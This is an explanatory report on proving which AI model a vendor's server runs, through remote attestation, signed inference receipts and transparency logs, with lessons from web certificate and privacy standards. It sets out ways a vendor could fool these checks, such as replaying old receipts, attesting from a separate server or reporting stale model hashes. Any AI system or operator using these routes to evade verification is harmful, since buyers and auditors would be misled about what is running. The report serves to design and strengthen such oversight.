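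A bigger obstacle is that the PCAOB's power depends on other laws. Companies listed on US stock markets must publish audited accounts, and only registered firms may audit them, so a firm barred by the board loses that business. Under the accord, by contrast, an AI developer can hire anyone it considers independent. If a new body barred its auditor, the developer could keep the auditor and still claim to have met its commitment.

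## Proving by cryptography what an AI system is running

Evaluators can spend months testing a model, and its developer can replace it the next day. Remote attestation lets a customer's computer check, while connected to the vendor's server, whether the server has loaded the same software that the evaluators tested. The IETF has published standards for the general method, but most of the documents that apply it to AI are drafts that no working group has adopted.

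Suppose for now that the vendor's agent uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and that the vendor runs the model on its own servers.

### Hashes, signatures and measurements

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. Anyone who applies it to the same file gets the same result, while changing a single bit gives a completely different one. SHA-256 is designed to make it practically impossible to find two files with the same hash, so 32 bytes are enough to identify a model of several hundred gigabytes.

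A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since.

The bank would learn little from a model hash signed by the vendor's ordinary software, because the vendor could sign any hash it liked. Remote attestation therefore starts from a hardware root of trust, a part of the chip that everyone has to trust because nothing beneath it can check it. This part protects a signing key that the computer's software cannot read, and the chip maker vouches for that key.

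When the computer starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it. These hashes are called measurements. The chip combines them in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. If the register contains R and the next program has the hash h, the new value is

R′ = H(R ‖ h)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The final value depends on every program and on the order in which they loaded. A malicious program can't erase its own measurement, because the program before it has already recorded it.

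Many server chips can also run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that the computer's other software cannot read or change. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Intel's TDX provide one. This matters for the bank because the vendor's own administrators might change the agent.

### The roles in the RATS architecture

Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM each have their own format for reporting measurements. The IETF's working group on Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) gave the parties and messages common names in RFC 9334, an informational document published in January 2023. An early draft, *RATS Arch & Terms* (2020), describes evidence as "believable information" that a system produces about itself.

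| Term | Meaning | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The system under examination | The vendor's server |
| Evidence | Signed measurements and other facts about the attester | The chip's signed report |
| Endorsement | A signed statement that vouches for the attester | The chip maker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip |
| Reference values | The measurements to expect | Hashes of the approved server program and model |
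| Verifier | Whoever checks the evidence | A service the bank trusts, or the bank's own software |
| Attestation result | The verifier's findings | The server matches the approved version |
| Relying party | Whoever acts on the result | The bank |

The verifier compares the evidence with the endorsements and reference values, and the bank then decides what to do with the result. It might let a server with slightly outdated software answer questions about opening hours but not issue refunds. The RATS working group's IETF charter excludes the format of such policies, so RATS standardises how a server reports what it is running and leaves each verifier and relying party to decide what is acceptable.

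The result can reach the bank in two ways. In the "background check" model, the bank sends the server's evidence to the verifier and waits for an answer. In the "passport" model, the vendor obtains a result in advance and shows it to many customers. A passport is quicker and works when the verifier is offline, but it may be out of date. A background check gives a fresher result, but an outside verifier learns which vendors the bank deals with and when.

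### The Entity Attestation Token

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and O'Donoghue, defines a common format for evidence. The IETF published it as RFC 9711, a Proposed Standard, in April 2025. The token is a signed list of "claims", such as the device's identifier, the name of its software and how it started up. It can use JSON, a text format, or CBOR, a more compact binary one. One token can contain others, so a server can report separately on its chip, its software and each model it runs.

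EAT has no claims specifically for AI. However, IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* lists RFC 10013, a July 2026 standard for reporting the hashes of measured components. These components can include data in a file system, so a server could report the hash of a weights file without a new AI standard. The sender and recipient of the report would still have to agree on which files to hash and how.

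### The bank checks one answer

The bank can't use a report on how the server started to determine which model answered a particular customer. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a token for a single inference, meaning one request and the model's answer. Tsyrulnikov works for Cyntrisec, which has built software to issue and check these tokens.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund. The bank's computer forwards the message to the agent with a fresh random number, called a nonce. A program in the server's protected environment runs the model and signs a receipt containing the nonce and hashes of the model, the message and the answer. The bank then checks the receipt. The values and the time limit here are invented.

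| Line in the receipt | Value | The bank's check |
|---|---|---|
| Format | AIR version 1 | The bank's software knows this format |
| Nonce | 7c41…e9 | It equals the number the bank just sent |
| Time | 10:02:07 | It is less than a minute old |
| Receipt number | 5b0e…13 | The bank has not seen it before |
| Model hash | 9f3a…27 | It equals the hash of the approved model |
| Request hash | c802…4d | It equals the hash of the message the bank sent |
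| Response hash | 11fe…90 | It equals the hash of the answer the bank received |
| Platform measurements | a67d…05 | They equal the reference values for the approved server program |
| Hash of the chip's report | e43b…78 | It equals the hash of the report the bank obtained separately |
| Signature | 64 bytes | It is valid under the server program's public key |

The receipt also gives the model's name and version. These are convenient labels, but they prove nothing because the operator can enter anything.

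Even if all these lines pass, the bank still has to check the chip's report, because any computer can create a signing key and a signature alone does not show that protected hardware produced the receipt. The bank must confirm that a genuine chip signed the report and that the report contains the public key that verifies the receipt's signature. The AIR draft does not specify the details of this step, which depend on the type of hardware.

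### Changed weights and old tokens

If the vendor retrains the model on a few hundred more conversations, the weights change and so does their hash. The new receipt has a valid signature and the right nonce, but its model hash doesn't match the approved one, so the bank rejects the answer.

A dishonest vendor could edit the hash in the receipt, but the signature would then fail. If it instead altered the server program to always report the old hash, the program's own measurement would change and no longer match the reference value. The reference value can be trusted only if someone has read the program's source code and confirmed that the approved version hashes the model it runs.

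A different hash does not show how much has changed. Converting the same weights to another file format can change the hash as completely as replacing the model would, even if the agent behaves exactly as before.

Suppose the vendor records a receipt on Monday, when the approved model is running, and sends it again on Friday, when a different model is running. If Friday's request included a new nonce, the old receipt fails. But the nonce is optional in AIR, and a bank that doesn't send one has to rely on the time in the receipt and on its record of past receipt numbers. The time is weak protection on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, because the protected program takes it from the host computer's clock.

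Genuine evidence can also come from the wrong machine. A vendor might keep one server with the approved software to answer attestation requests while another handles customers. Preventing this requires tying the evidence to the particular encrypted connection. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel*, warns that attackers can exploit a missing tie and cites a serious vulnerability recorded in 2026. *Session-Bound Agent Identity* (2026) describes a broader version of this problem, in which each separate check succeeds but the combined result validates the wrong session, customer or agent.

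Software that follows the general design may still leave out a check. In *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, Sokolov (2026) reports testing Veraison, an open-source verifier, with a simulated security chip. The verifier accepted the correct measurements and rejected both a changed measurement and a report with one altered byte. But its sample code for this type of chip never compared the nonce in the report with the one it expected. Sokolov did not try a replay, but concluded that the verifier could have accepted an old report as fresh.

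### What the AI drafts add

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes EAT claims that would identify an AI agent's model and training data, give the hash of the model's weights and architecture, and list the functions the agent may perform and the online services it may call. An agent that uses several models would report each one separately, and each model's owner could sign the claims about that model.

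A chip's signature supports some of these claims more than others. A program can calculate the hash of the weights itself, but it can't determine from a finished model which data the developer used to train it. For that, the program has to rely on information someone supplies, so the chip's signature would show that an approved program made the statement, not that the statement is true.

The AIR draft is narrower, covering only one request at a time. In the current version, from July 2026, Tsyrulnikov stresses that a receipt is evidence and "not an appraisal verdict". The March version reported successful tests on commercial cloud hardware, but both programs it listed for checking receipts came from Cyntrisec.

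Sokolov proposes a record of what agents do rather than what they answer. It would contain hashes of the agent's authority to act, the action, its outcome and the evidence about the platform. For a refund, the authority might be the bank's instruction that the agent may pay up to €50. The bank would then decide separately whether the server was in an approved state and whether the agent had permission, because a server in an approved state can still issue an unauthorised refund of €500.

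An operator may also update an agent's model, tools or policies at any time, including during a connection that stays open for hours, as Jiang and Wang (2025) point out in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*. If the bank checks the agent at 9:00 and the vendor gives the agent access to bank transfers at 9:20, the original evidence is misleading from then on. Jiang and Wang want the bank to be able to request fresh evidence over the same connection before any high-impact operation.

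That idea has gone furthest in the IETF. Its SEAT working group, which combines attestation with encrypted connections, has adopted the document that Mihalcea edits. The document includes this use of attestation for AI agents and cites Jiang and Wang. It sets out what a future protocol should achieve but does not define it.

| Draft | Latest version | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Wang, changes during a connection | November 2025 | Individual draft, due to expire in May 2026 |
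| Messous and colleagues, claims for agents | 23 February 2026 | Individual draft, due to expire in August 2026 |
| Tsyrulnikov, receipts for single answers | 5 July 2026 | Individual draft |
| Mihalcea, goals and uses for attested connections | July 2026 | Adopted by SEAT |
| Sokolov, records of agents' actions | 31 August 2026 | Individual draft |

IETF records list no AI-specific draft among the RATS group's own documents at the end of November 2026. They also list an intellectual property disclosure for AIR, which usually means that someone believes a patent or patent application may cover part of it. People keep submitting new individual drafts. On 25 and 26 November, Elekula submitted versions of two drafts about proving which model a server has loaded and linking that model to the answers. Others have lapsed, such as *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token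 (EAT) in Agentic AI*, from 2025.

RATS has, however, adopted a draft called *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026). It defines a format in which attached devices, such as graphics processors (GPUs), report their identity, firmware and configuration. This matters for AI because large models run mostly on GPUs, and a report from the main processor doesn't by itself establish what state an attached GPU is in. The group's first version is dated 30 October 2026. AIR's March version had measurement formats only for Nitro Enclaves and TDX, and none for a GPU.

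### Signed models and lists of ingredients

Attestation checks a running server, but someone may have tampered with the model before it reached the server. With model signing, the publisher hashes each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The vendor checks the signature, then checks the files against the list before loading them. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, offers an open specification and free software for this.

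Signing a model protects users from copies altered on a download site, which are dangerous because some model formats can run hidden code as they load. It does not protect them from a publisher who signs a bad model or a backdoor that entered through the training data.

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a system, such as its models, datasets and software libraries. It extends the software bill of materials, whose two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI. If researchers find a security flaw in a library, the bank can search the list to see whether the agent uses that library. Messous and colleagues propose including a link to the software list, or a hash of the list, in the attestation token. A matching hash would show that the bank has the right list, but not that the list is complete.

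*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed chain from the training data through the weights and the server to each answer. The chain would also cover quantisation, in which a developer stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Quantisation changes the weights' hash, so without a signed link the bank could not connect the smaller model to the original. The proposal is an individual draft dated 31 March 2026.

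### SCITT and its public log

A company can sign its documents and still show different ones to different customers, or quietly drop an unfavourable one. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a system of public records that makes this harder. The system, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), generalises a method already used for website certificates. The IETF published the architecture as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, in June 2026.

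Someone first signs a statement about a product, such as a test report or a bill of materials. A transparency service checks that the statement meets its registration rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. This SCITT receipt is signed proof that the log has recorded someone else's statement, whereas an AIR receipt is the server's signed description of its own work.

Many such logs use a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes. Suppose a log contains four statements with the hashes h₁ to h₄. The service calculates H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and H(h₃ ‖ h₄), then hashes the two results together to get a single hash, the root. To prove that the third statement is in the log, it supplies h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). Anyone can combine these with h₃ and check that the result matches the root. In a log of a million statements, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. Changing or removing an old statement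 would change the root, so anyone who had kept the earlier root could detect it.

A dishonest service might still show different logs to different people, so outside auditors need access to compare them. Birkholz and colleagues also acknowledge that transparency can't stop someone from signing a false statement, but it preserves the evidence so that others can later hold the signer responsible.

SCITT was designed with software in mind but works whatever a statement contains, and many people want to use it for AI. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed 39 related drafts in late November 2026, many of them about recording what AI agents do. The working group had adopted none of the 39.

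### What a valid token leaves open

*Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) warns that a "valid" attestation does not make a system secure, and Tsyrulnikov says the same of model hashes. A hash of the weights also leaves out much of what determines an agent's behaviour, such as its instructions and connected tools, which the vendor can change without touching the weights. The evidence would have to include hashes of those settings too, and a verifier would need to know which combinations are safe.

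A measured program can report false information. If the approved program has a bug and hashes one copy of the model while running another, the receipt will be false even though every signature is valid. Similarly, Sokolov's record can show that the agent's software reported a €50 refund, but only the bank's payment records can show that the money moved.

Attestation reduces how much the bank has to trust the vendor, but the bank must then trust the chip maker, the supplier of the reference values and the operator of the verifier. Sokolov writes that combining the two kinds of evidence "relocates" trust assumptions and does not remove them. The AIR draft assumes that the hardware works correctly and offers no way to revoke receipts from a compromised chip. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected hardware, sometimes by attaching equipment to the machine, and a vendor that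 owns its servers has the physical access to do the same.

AIR version 1 also permits only one signature method, Ed25519, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Allowing only one method stops an attacker from switching a receipt to a weaker one, but moving to a stronger one would require a new version of the format.

Some time always passes between a server producing evidence and the bank acting on it, and the vendor could change a setting in between. Mihalcea notes that frequent checks shorten this gap but can't remove it, and knows of no current system that guarantees every later change will follow an agreed policy.

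Receipts can also reveal private information, even though they contain hashes instead of messages. If an agent's only possible answers are "refund approved" and "refund refused", anyone who obtains the receipt can hash both phrases and see which one matches.

### Tying an audit result to a model

Despite these limits, attestation could show buyers whether they are using the version that the auditor tested. A laboratory that attacked the bank's customer-service agent could sign a statement like this invented one:

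| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| Signed by | The laboratory |
| Tested version | Hashes of the model, the agent's instructions and its tool settings |
| Test | 1,000 attempts to obtain an improper refund |
| Result | 8 succeeded, and the agreed limit was 10 |
| Conditions | No refund above €50 |
| Valid until | 31 March 2027, or until any of the hashes changes |

During the test, the laboratory would send a new nonce with each attack and keep the receipts. Otherwise it would have only the vendor's word for which version it had attacked. The laboratory would then register the signed statement in a SCITT log. Each time the bank connected to the agent, its software would request fresh evidence and compare the hashes with those in the statement. If the vendor had changed the model, the hashes would not match, and the bank could send refund requests to its staff until the laboratory had tested the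 new version.

This would implement the automatic expiry that Brundage and colleagues proposed for audit findings. SCITT also lets several organisations attach statements to the same product. If another laboratory later found a way to obtain refunds, it could register a warning beside the original result, and the vendor could not delete it.

There is still no agreed way to calculate a model's hash. AIR hashes the weights and allows three methods, while the draft by Messous and colleagues hashes the weights and the architecture together. Two laboratories could therefore report different hashes for the same model without either making a mistake. The two drafts also use different numeric codes for the hash field, so software written for one would not recognise the field in the other.

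Auditors have no standard format for the signed result either. The SCITT list includes individual drafts on recording test criteria before a test starts, on measurements by third parties, and on linking the release of model weights to the server that loads them. None specifies what an AI audit must contain.

Someone must also decide whose signatures to accept. RFC 9943 lets each log set its own rules for registration, so a log might accept audit statements only from accredited laboratories. For a log to check accreditation automatically, accreditation bodies would need to publish the laboratories' public keys and update the list when they suspend or withdraw an accreditation.

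The hardest case is a vendor that rents its model. The vendor's server never holds the weights and can't hash them, so the evidence has to come from the developer that runs the model. Messous and colleagues suggest including the model's identifier in the token, so that a verifier can compare it with a statement from the developer. The bank would then know which model the vendor says it uses, but this is weaker evidence than a measurement. Stronger proof would require the developer to run the model in attested hardware and pass the evidence on to its customers' customers. A large developer might also serve the same model in several forms on different chips. Each form would have its own hash, and the laboratory would have to test them all or show that they behave alike.

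A vendor that runs its own model doesn't have to wait for all the standards. It could agree on a hashing method with the laboratory, have the hashes printed in the test report and give the bank a way to request fresh evidence. The bank would have to write its own software to compare that evidence with the report, and would probably need different software for the next vendor.

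## What open web standards achieved for security and privacy

People have worked on the bank's problem for longer on the web than in AI. The bank's customers need no special software to check that its website is genuine, because all browsers read the same certificate format and check certificates automatically. Companies and campaigners also tried to standardise promises about privacy, with much less success.

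### How a browser decides which websites to trust

A website certificate links a domain name to a public key. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, then signs the certificate. Each browser has a list of trusted authorities and shows a warning if the signature doesn't lead back to one of them.

Any trusted certificate authority can issue a certificate for any website. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, put the number of trusted authorities at about 600 in 2011 and called each one a single point of failure. A criminal who obtained a certificate from the least careful authority could impersonate a bank, however careful the bank's own authority was.

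Browser makers rely on outside auditors to check certificate authorities. Under WebTrust, a set of criteria from the American and Canadian accounting institutes, an accountant gives an opinion on the authority's claims. Under the standards of ETSI, the European telecommunications body, a certification body issues a certificate.

### DigiNotar had both kinds of audit

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included government ministries, lawyers and notaries. *Independent Auditors' Report* (de Bruijn, 2008), a WebTrust opinion from PricewaterhouseCoopers, found that DigiNotar's claims about its strictest type of website certificate were fairly stated, apart from one missing data field. The opinion warned that errors or fraud might go undetected and that later changes could make its conclusions invalid. In November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers' certification arm issued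 DigiNotar's management system an ETSI certificate that was valid for three years, with yearly surveillance audits (PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2010).

An intruder broke in seven months later. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder enters through DigiNotar's public web servers |
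| 1 July | The intruder reaches the network that holds the certificate servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| 19 July | DigiNotar repairs a broken routine check and discovers false certificates |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran reports a warning from the Chrome browser |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

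After an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued website certificates, someone used a false certificate for Google's sites to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't be sure they had found them all, because the intruder had tampered with the logs. Browser makers therefore had to stop trusting every certificate DigiNotar had issued.

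DigiNotar's security failures were basic. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011) reported a weak password that opened all the certificate servers, unpatched software on the public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers examined. *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* (Frantzen, 2011) reported that the Dutch regulator concluded DigiNotar had broken the ETSI standard on quite a few points. Yearly audits had not brought DigiNotar into compliance.

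Chrome exposed the attack on DigiNotar when it automatically rejected a Google certificate that DigiNotar had issued. Google had built extra checks for its own certificates into the browser, but most other websites had no such protection. DigiNotar had known about the intrusion since July but had not told the public.

### A public log of certificates

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed a way for any website owner to discover false certificates. Certificate authorities send each certificate to public logs, which anyone can read. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. Browsers refuse certificates without valid timestamps.

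Laurie and colleagues, who worked at Google, point out that the logs make false certificates visible but don't prevent an authority from issuing them. The bank knows which certificates it ordered, so it can raise the alarm if an unfamiliar one for its domain appears in a log. An intruder like DigiNotar's would have to either log the false certificate, where Google could see it, or use one that browsers reject.

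The log's operator might delete an embarrassing entry. To prevent this, the log stores the certificates in a hash tree like the one in SCITT and regularly signs the root. Suppose the log holds three certificates on Monday and seven on Friday. The letters a to f stand for the hashes of the first six certificates, and j for the hash of the seventh. Each remaining letter stands for the hash of the two values directly below it.

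```
 Monday              Friday

 root M              root F
  /  \              /      \
 g    c           k          l
/ \             /   \       / \
a  b           g     h     i   j
              / \   / \   / \
             a   b c   d e   f
```

Someone who kept Monday's root wants to know whether the first three certificates are still there, unchanged. The log supplies only c, d, g and l. The checker then makes two calculations:

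1. H(g ‖ c) must equal Monday's root.
2. H(c ‖ d) gives h, H(g ‖ h) gives k, and H(k ‖ l) must equal Friday's root.

If the log had removed or altered the second certificate, b and g would have changed, and no value of g would then fit both roots. Like SCITT's proofs, this proof stays short as the log grows.

Each log also publishes a list of the authorities whose certificates it accepts. This keeps out spam and ensures that every entry can be traced to a company that can be held responsible.

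### Browser makers enforce the log

Browser makers made Certificate Transparency compulsory although its specification was an Experimental RFC, which is outside the IETF's standards track. According to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome began with the strictest type of certificate in 2015 and extended the rule to all publicly trusted certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Firefox did not enforce it on desktop computers until version 135, as Keeler (2025) announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*. By then website owners had little to change, because their certificates already had to satisfy Chrome and Safari.

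The logs soon helped expose certificates that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had wrongly issued. After Google discovered a false certificate for google.com in 2015, Symantec disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more in a few minutes using only the public logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

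Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. It also demanded new assessments against three sets of WebTrust criteria and a separate security audit, so the logs supplemented audits rather than replacing them.

More problems emerged in January 2017, when someone posted a list of suspicious Symantec certificates on a public Mozilla forum. Google said that the number of suspect certificates grew from 127 to at least 30,000 as it asked more questions, and that Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. Symantec called Google's account exaggerated.

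Removing Symantec was much harder than removing DigiNotar. Symantec had issued more than 30% of all certificates valid in early 2015, so an abrupt ban would have broken a large part of the web and taught people to ignore warnings. ENISA had noted in 2011 that an authority with a quarter of the market might be too large to fail. Browser makers avoided the problem by withdrawing trust in stages. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gave site owners until April 2018 to replace the oldest certificates and until October to replace the rest. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

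Some participants in Google's online discussion objected that the ban punished thousands of honest website owners for Symantec's mistakes. The objection had some merit, but the owners could get certificates elsewhere, whereas users could not protect themselves from a careless authority. The case also shows how much the system depends on a few companies. Google wrote the log specification, owns the most popular browser and runs some of the most valuable targets for false certificates. No voter or court had chosen it to police the market, although its interests matched the public's in this case.

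### P3P and the codes that meant nothing

A powerful browser maker also supported privacy standards. W3C published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002 so that browsers could read privacy policies for their users. A site wrote a full policy in a machine-readable format and could add a compact policy, a string of short codes describing its use of cookies (small files that let sites recognise a visitor). For example, TEL means the site may use data for telemarketing, and PHY means it collects details such as a postal address or phone number.

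Microsoft built support for compact policies into Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser. By default, the browser blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertising companies, if they came without a compact policy or with one that declared certain unwelcome practices. This gave companies a strong reason to send a compact policy but no reason to make it accurate, because the browser only checked for unwelcome combinations of codes and ignored anything it didn't recognise.

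In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected P3P compact policies from 33,139 websites and checked them for errors that a computer can detect, such as invalid codes, missing information and contradictions. For instance, a site that declares TEL without PHY states that it telephones people but doesn't collect their phone numbers. They found errors at 11,176 sites, or 34%, and 98% of the faulty policies got past Internet Explorer's default filter. Of all the sites, 79% lacked the full policy that P3P requires.

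Some of these errors were typos, but others were hardly accidental. Amazon's whole compact policy was the invalid code "AMZN", and Facebook's had once been "HONK". A Microsoft support page recommended an invalid three-code policy to stop the browser from blocking cookies, and Leon and colleagues found that exact policy on 2,756 sites.

Codes without these errors could be just as misleading. Another 4,360 sites used such codes from a policy on a technical blog. The researchers examined 30 of these sites by hand. Half had no human-readable privacy policy, and none of the policies at the other half properly matched the codes. The 34% figure is therefore a minimum for the share of sites with faulty policies.

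Leon and colleagues thought Microsoft could have reduced the errors by making the browser reject faulty policies, but that sites might then make errors that are harder to detect. A browser can check whether a policy is well formed, but not what a company does with the data on its own servers.

Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that consumers could rely on the statements in a P3P policy, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against deceptive policies. One proposed trick was to add a meaningless code that amounted to "just kidding", but Cranor (2002) warned in January of that year that the FTC might treat this as deception. By 2010, however, the FTC had brought no case over a policy written for computers. Microsoft later dropped P3P from its browsers.

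### TRUSTe and the sites that wanted a seal

TRUSTe sold websites a seal to display if they met its privacy rules. Its staff could in principle have caught the false statements that Internet Explorer missed. But Leon and colleagues found errors at 134 of the 391 TRUSTe-certified sites with compact policies (34%), about the same share as in the full sample.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) examined whether sites with the seal were safer, using data from the company SiteAdvisor on about half a million of the most popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites, downloaded their programs and signed up for their emails. The company gave unfavourable ratings to sites that, for example, distributed spyware or sent large amounts of junk mail.

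| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. A visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. The difference remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he included only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

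Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, since a dubious site gains more from a seal than a famous one does. TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' descriptions of themselves, charged up to $7,999 a year, and withdrew only two certificates in its first ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe's earliest members also had a better record than later ones. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006.

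TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Edelman disclosed that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which measured things TRUSTe's rules didn't cover, such as how much email a site sent. TRUSTe may have kept a narrow promise about privacy policies while visitors read its seal as a general sign of safety. A buyer can misread an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the same way.

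BBBOnLine, a stricter rival to TRUSTe, did better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, although that is too few sites to prove much. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, built up a backlog and eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped promised yearly reviews in more than 1,000 cases, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

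### Do Not Track and its successor

Unlike P3P, in which companies described their own practices, Do Not Track let users tell companies that they did not want to be tracked. The browser added the line "DNT: 1" to each request it sent. Browser makers began to include the option in 2011, and W3C set up a working group that year to define how websites should respond to the signal.

Browser makers, advertising companies, academics and privacy campaigners all took part, and the group worked on a public mailing list. They agreed on the signal but not on what it meant. Many campaigners wanted advertising companies that received the signal to stop collecting data about what the person read on other companies' sites, such as news sites. The industry was prepared to stop using that data to choose advertisements, but wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as measuring audiences and detecting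 fraud.

In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default setting did not express a user's choice, and their trade alliance said its members need not honour signals sent that way. The objection had some logic, but advertisers also could have lost far more money by honouring the signal from every user of a popular browser than from the small minority who would have chosen to send it.

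The alliance left the group in 2013, and W3C closed it in January 2019, citing too little use of the standard. Better chairing would probably not have saved the group. The companies that had to change their behaviour would have lost money under any strong definition, and they could ignore the group's decisions because the standard was voluntary. A 2013 California law required websites only to disclose how they responded to the signal.

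Global Privacy Control, which a group of publishers, browser makers and researchers launched in 2020, is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. Its signal is also a single line, "Sec-GPC: 1". But by then California had settled the question that divided the Do Not Track group. The state had given residents a right to stop businesses from selling their personal information, and its rules required businesses to treat such a browser signal as a valid request.

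In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle California's allegations, including that it ignored Global Privacy Control, a signal browsers send to opt users out of the sale of their data. Colorado, Connecticut and several other states now also require businesses to honour such signals, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring browsers to offer one from January 2027. An investigator can switch the signal on, visit a site and check whether the browser still sends data to advertising companies. This test is easy to run, but it doesn't reveal what the site later shares from its own servers. In states without such a law, a business can generally ignore the signal.

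### C2PA and the missing credential

C2PA, a consortium that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, has a standard for recording where images, video and sound come from. A camera, editing program or AI image generator attaches a signed record, called a content credential, to the file. The record can list the device, the edits and any use of AI, and contains a hash that reveals later changes.

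As with website certificates, a viewer needs to know which signers to trust. In 2025 C2PA opened a conformance programme that checks products against its specification and security requirements. Products that pass appear on a public list, and their makers can get signing certificates from authorities on C2PA's trust list. Google's Pixel 10 phone was among the first to pass, at the higher of two assurance levels.

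A camera can still sign an image that it should not. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the signing certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer showed that the camera would sign an image that had no valid credential of its own.

Many companies can now create credentials, but far fewer display them. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a content credential to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. The test used a single video, so it can't establish a general rate of use, but it shows how easily a credential can fail to reach viewers.

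Nearly every legitimate website now has a certificate recorded in a log, so Chrome can block sites that don't. Platforms can't block every picture without a credential because most genuine pictures have none, so a forger can remove the credential without the picture being blocked. California has tried to increase the pressure on platforms with another 2025 law, which requires the largest ones to show users provenance information from 2027.

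### What AI has, and what it lacks

The table compares the standards by the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| | Who could punish a violator | Could outsiders see violations? | Automated check | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Browser makers | Yes, in public logs | Rejects unlogged certificates | Not needed |
| P3P | Microsoft and regulators, but neither did so effectively | Only errors in the codes | Accepted nonsense | Existed on paper |
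| TRUSTe | TRUSTe, which the sites paid | Rarely | None | FTC action years later |
| Do Not Track | Nobody | Partly | None with any consequences | Disclosure only |
| Global Privacy Control | State regulators | Partly | A browser test | Yes, in some states |
| C2PA | Platforms, if they chose to | Yes, if the record survives | Detects altered files, not missing records | Beginning |

No company has the power over AI vendors that browser makers have over certificate authorities. Cloud companies that sell other firms' AI agents, large buyers and insurers come closest, but a vendor that one of them turns away can go to another. EU regulators will be able to order high-risk systems off the market, but the bank's refund agent probably doesn't count as high-risk.

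Public evidence about AI consists mostly of lists of certificate holders. Auditors normally share their findings only with the client, so outsiders can't check them the way Google checked Symantec, when it took a few minutes to find questionable certificates in the public Certificate Transparency logs. SCITT offers the same kind of log for test reports, but no one with market power requires vendors to use it. If a large cloud company accepted only agents whose test results were in a public log, vendors would have a reason to register their results.

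Automated checks, such as remote attestation and repeatable attacks, are further along, but P3P is a warning about how buyers use them. If a bank's purchasing software only checks that a vendor has supplied a certificate or a signed token, vendors will learn to supply whatever passes with the least effort.

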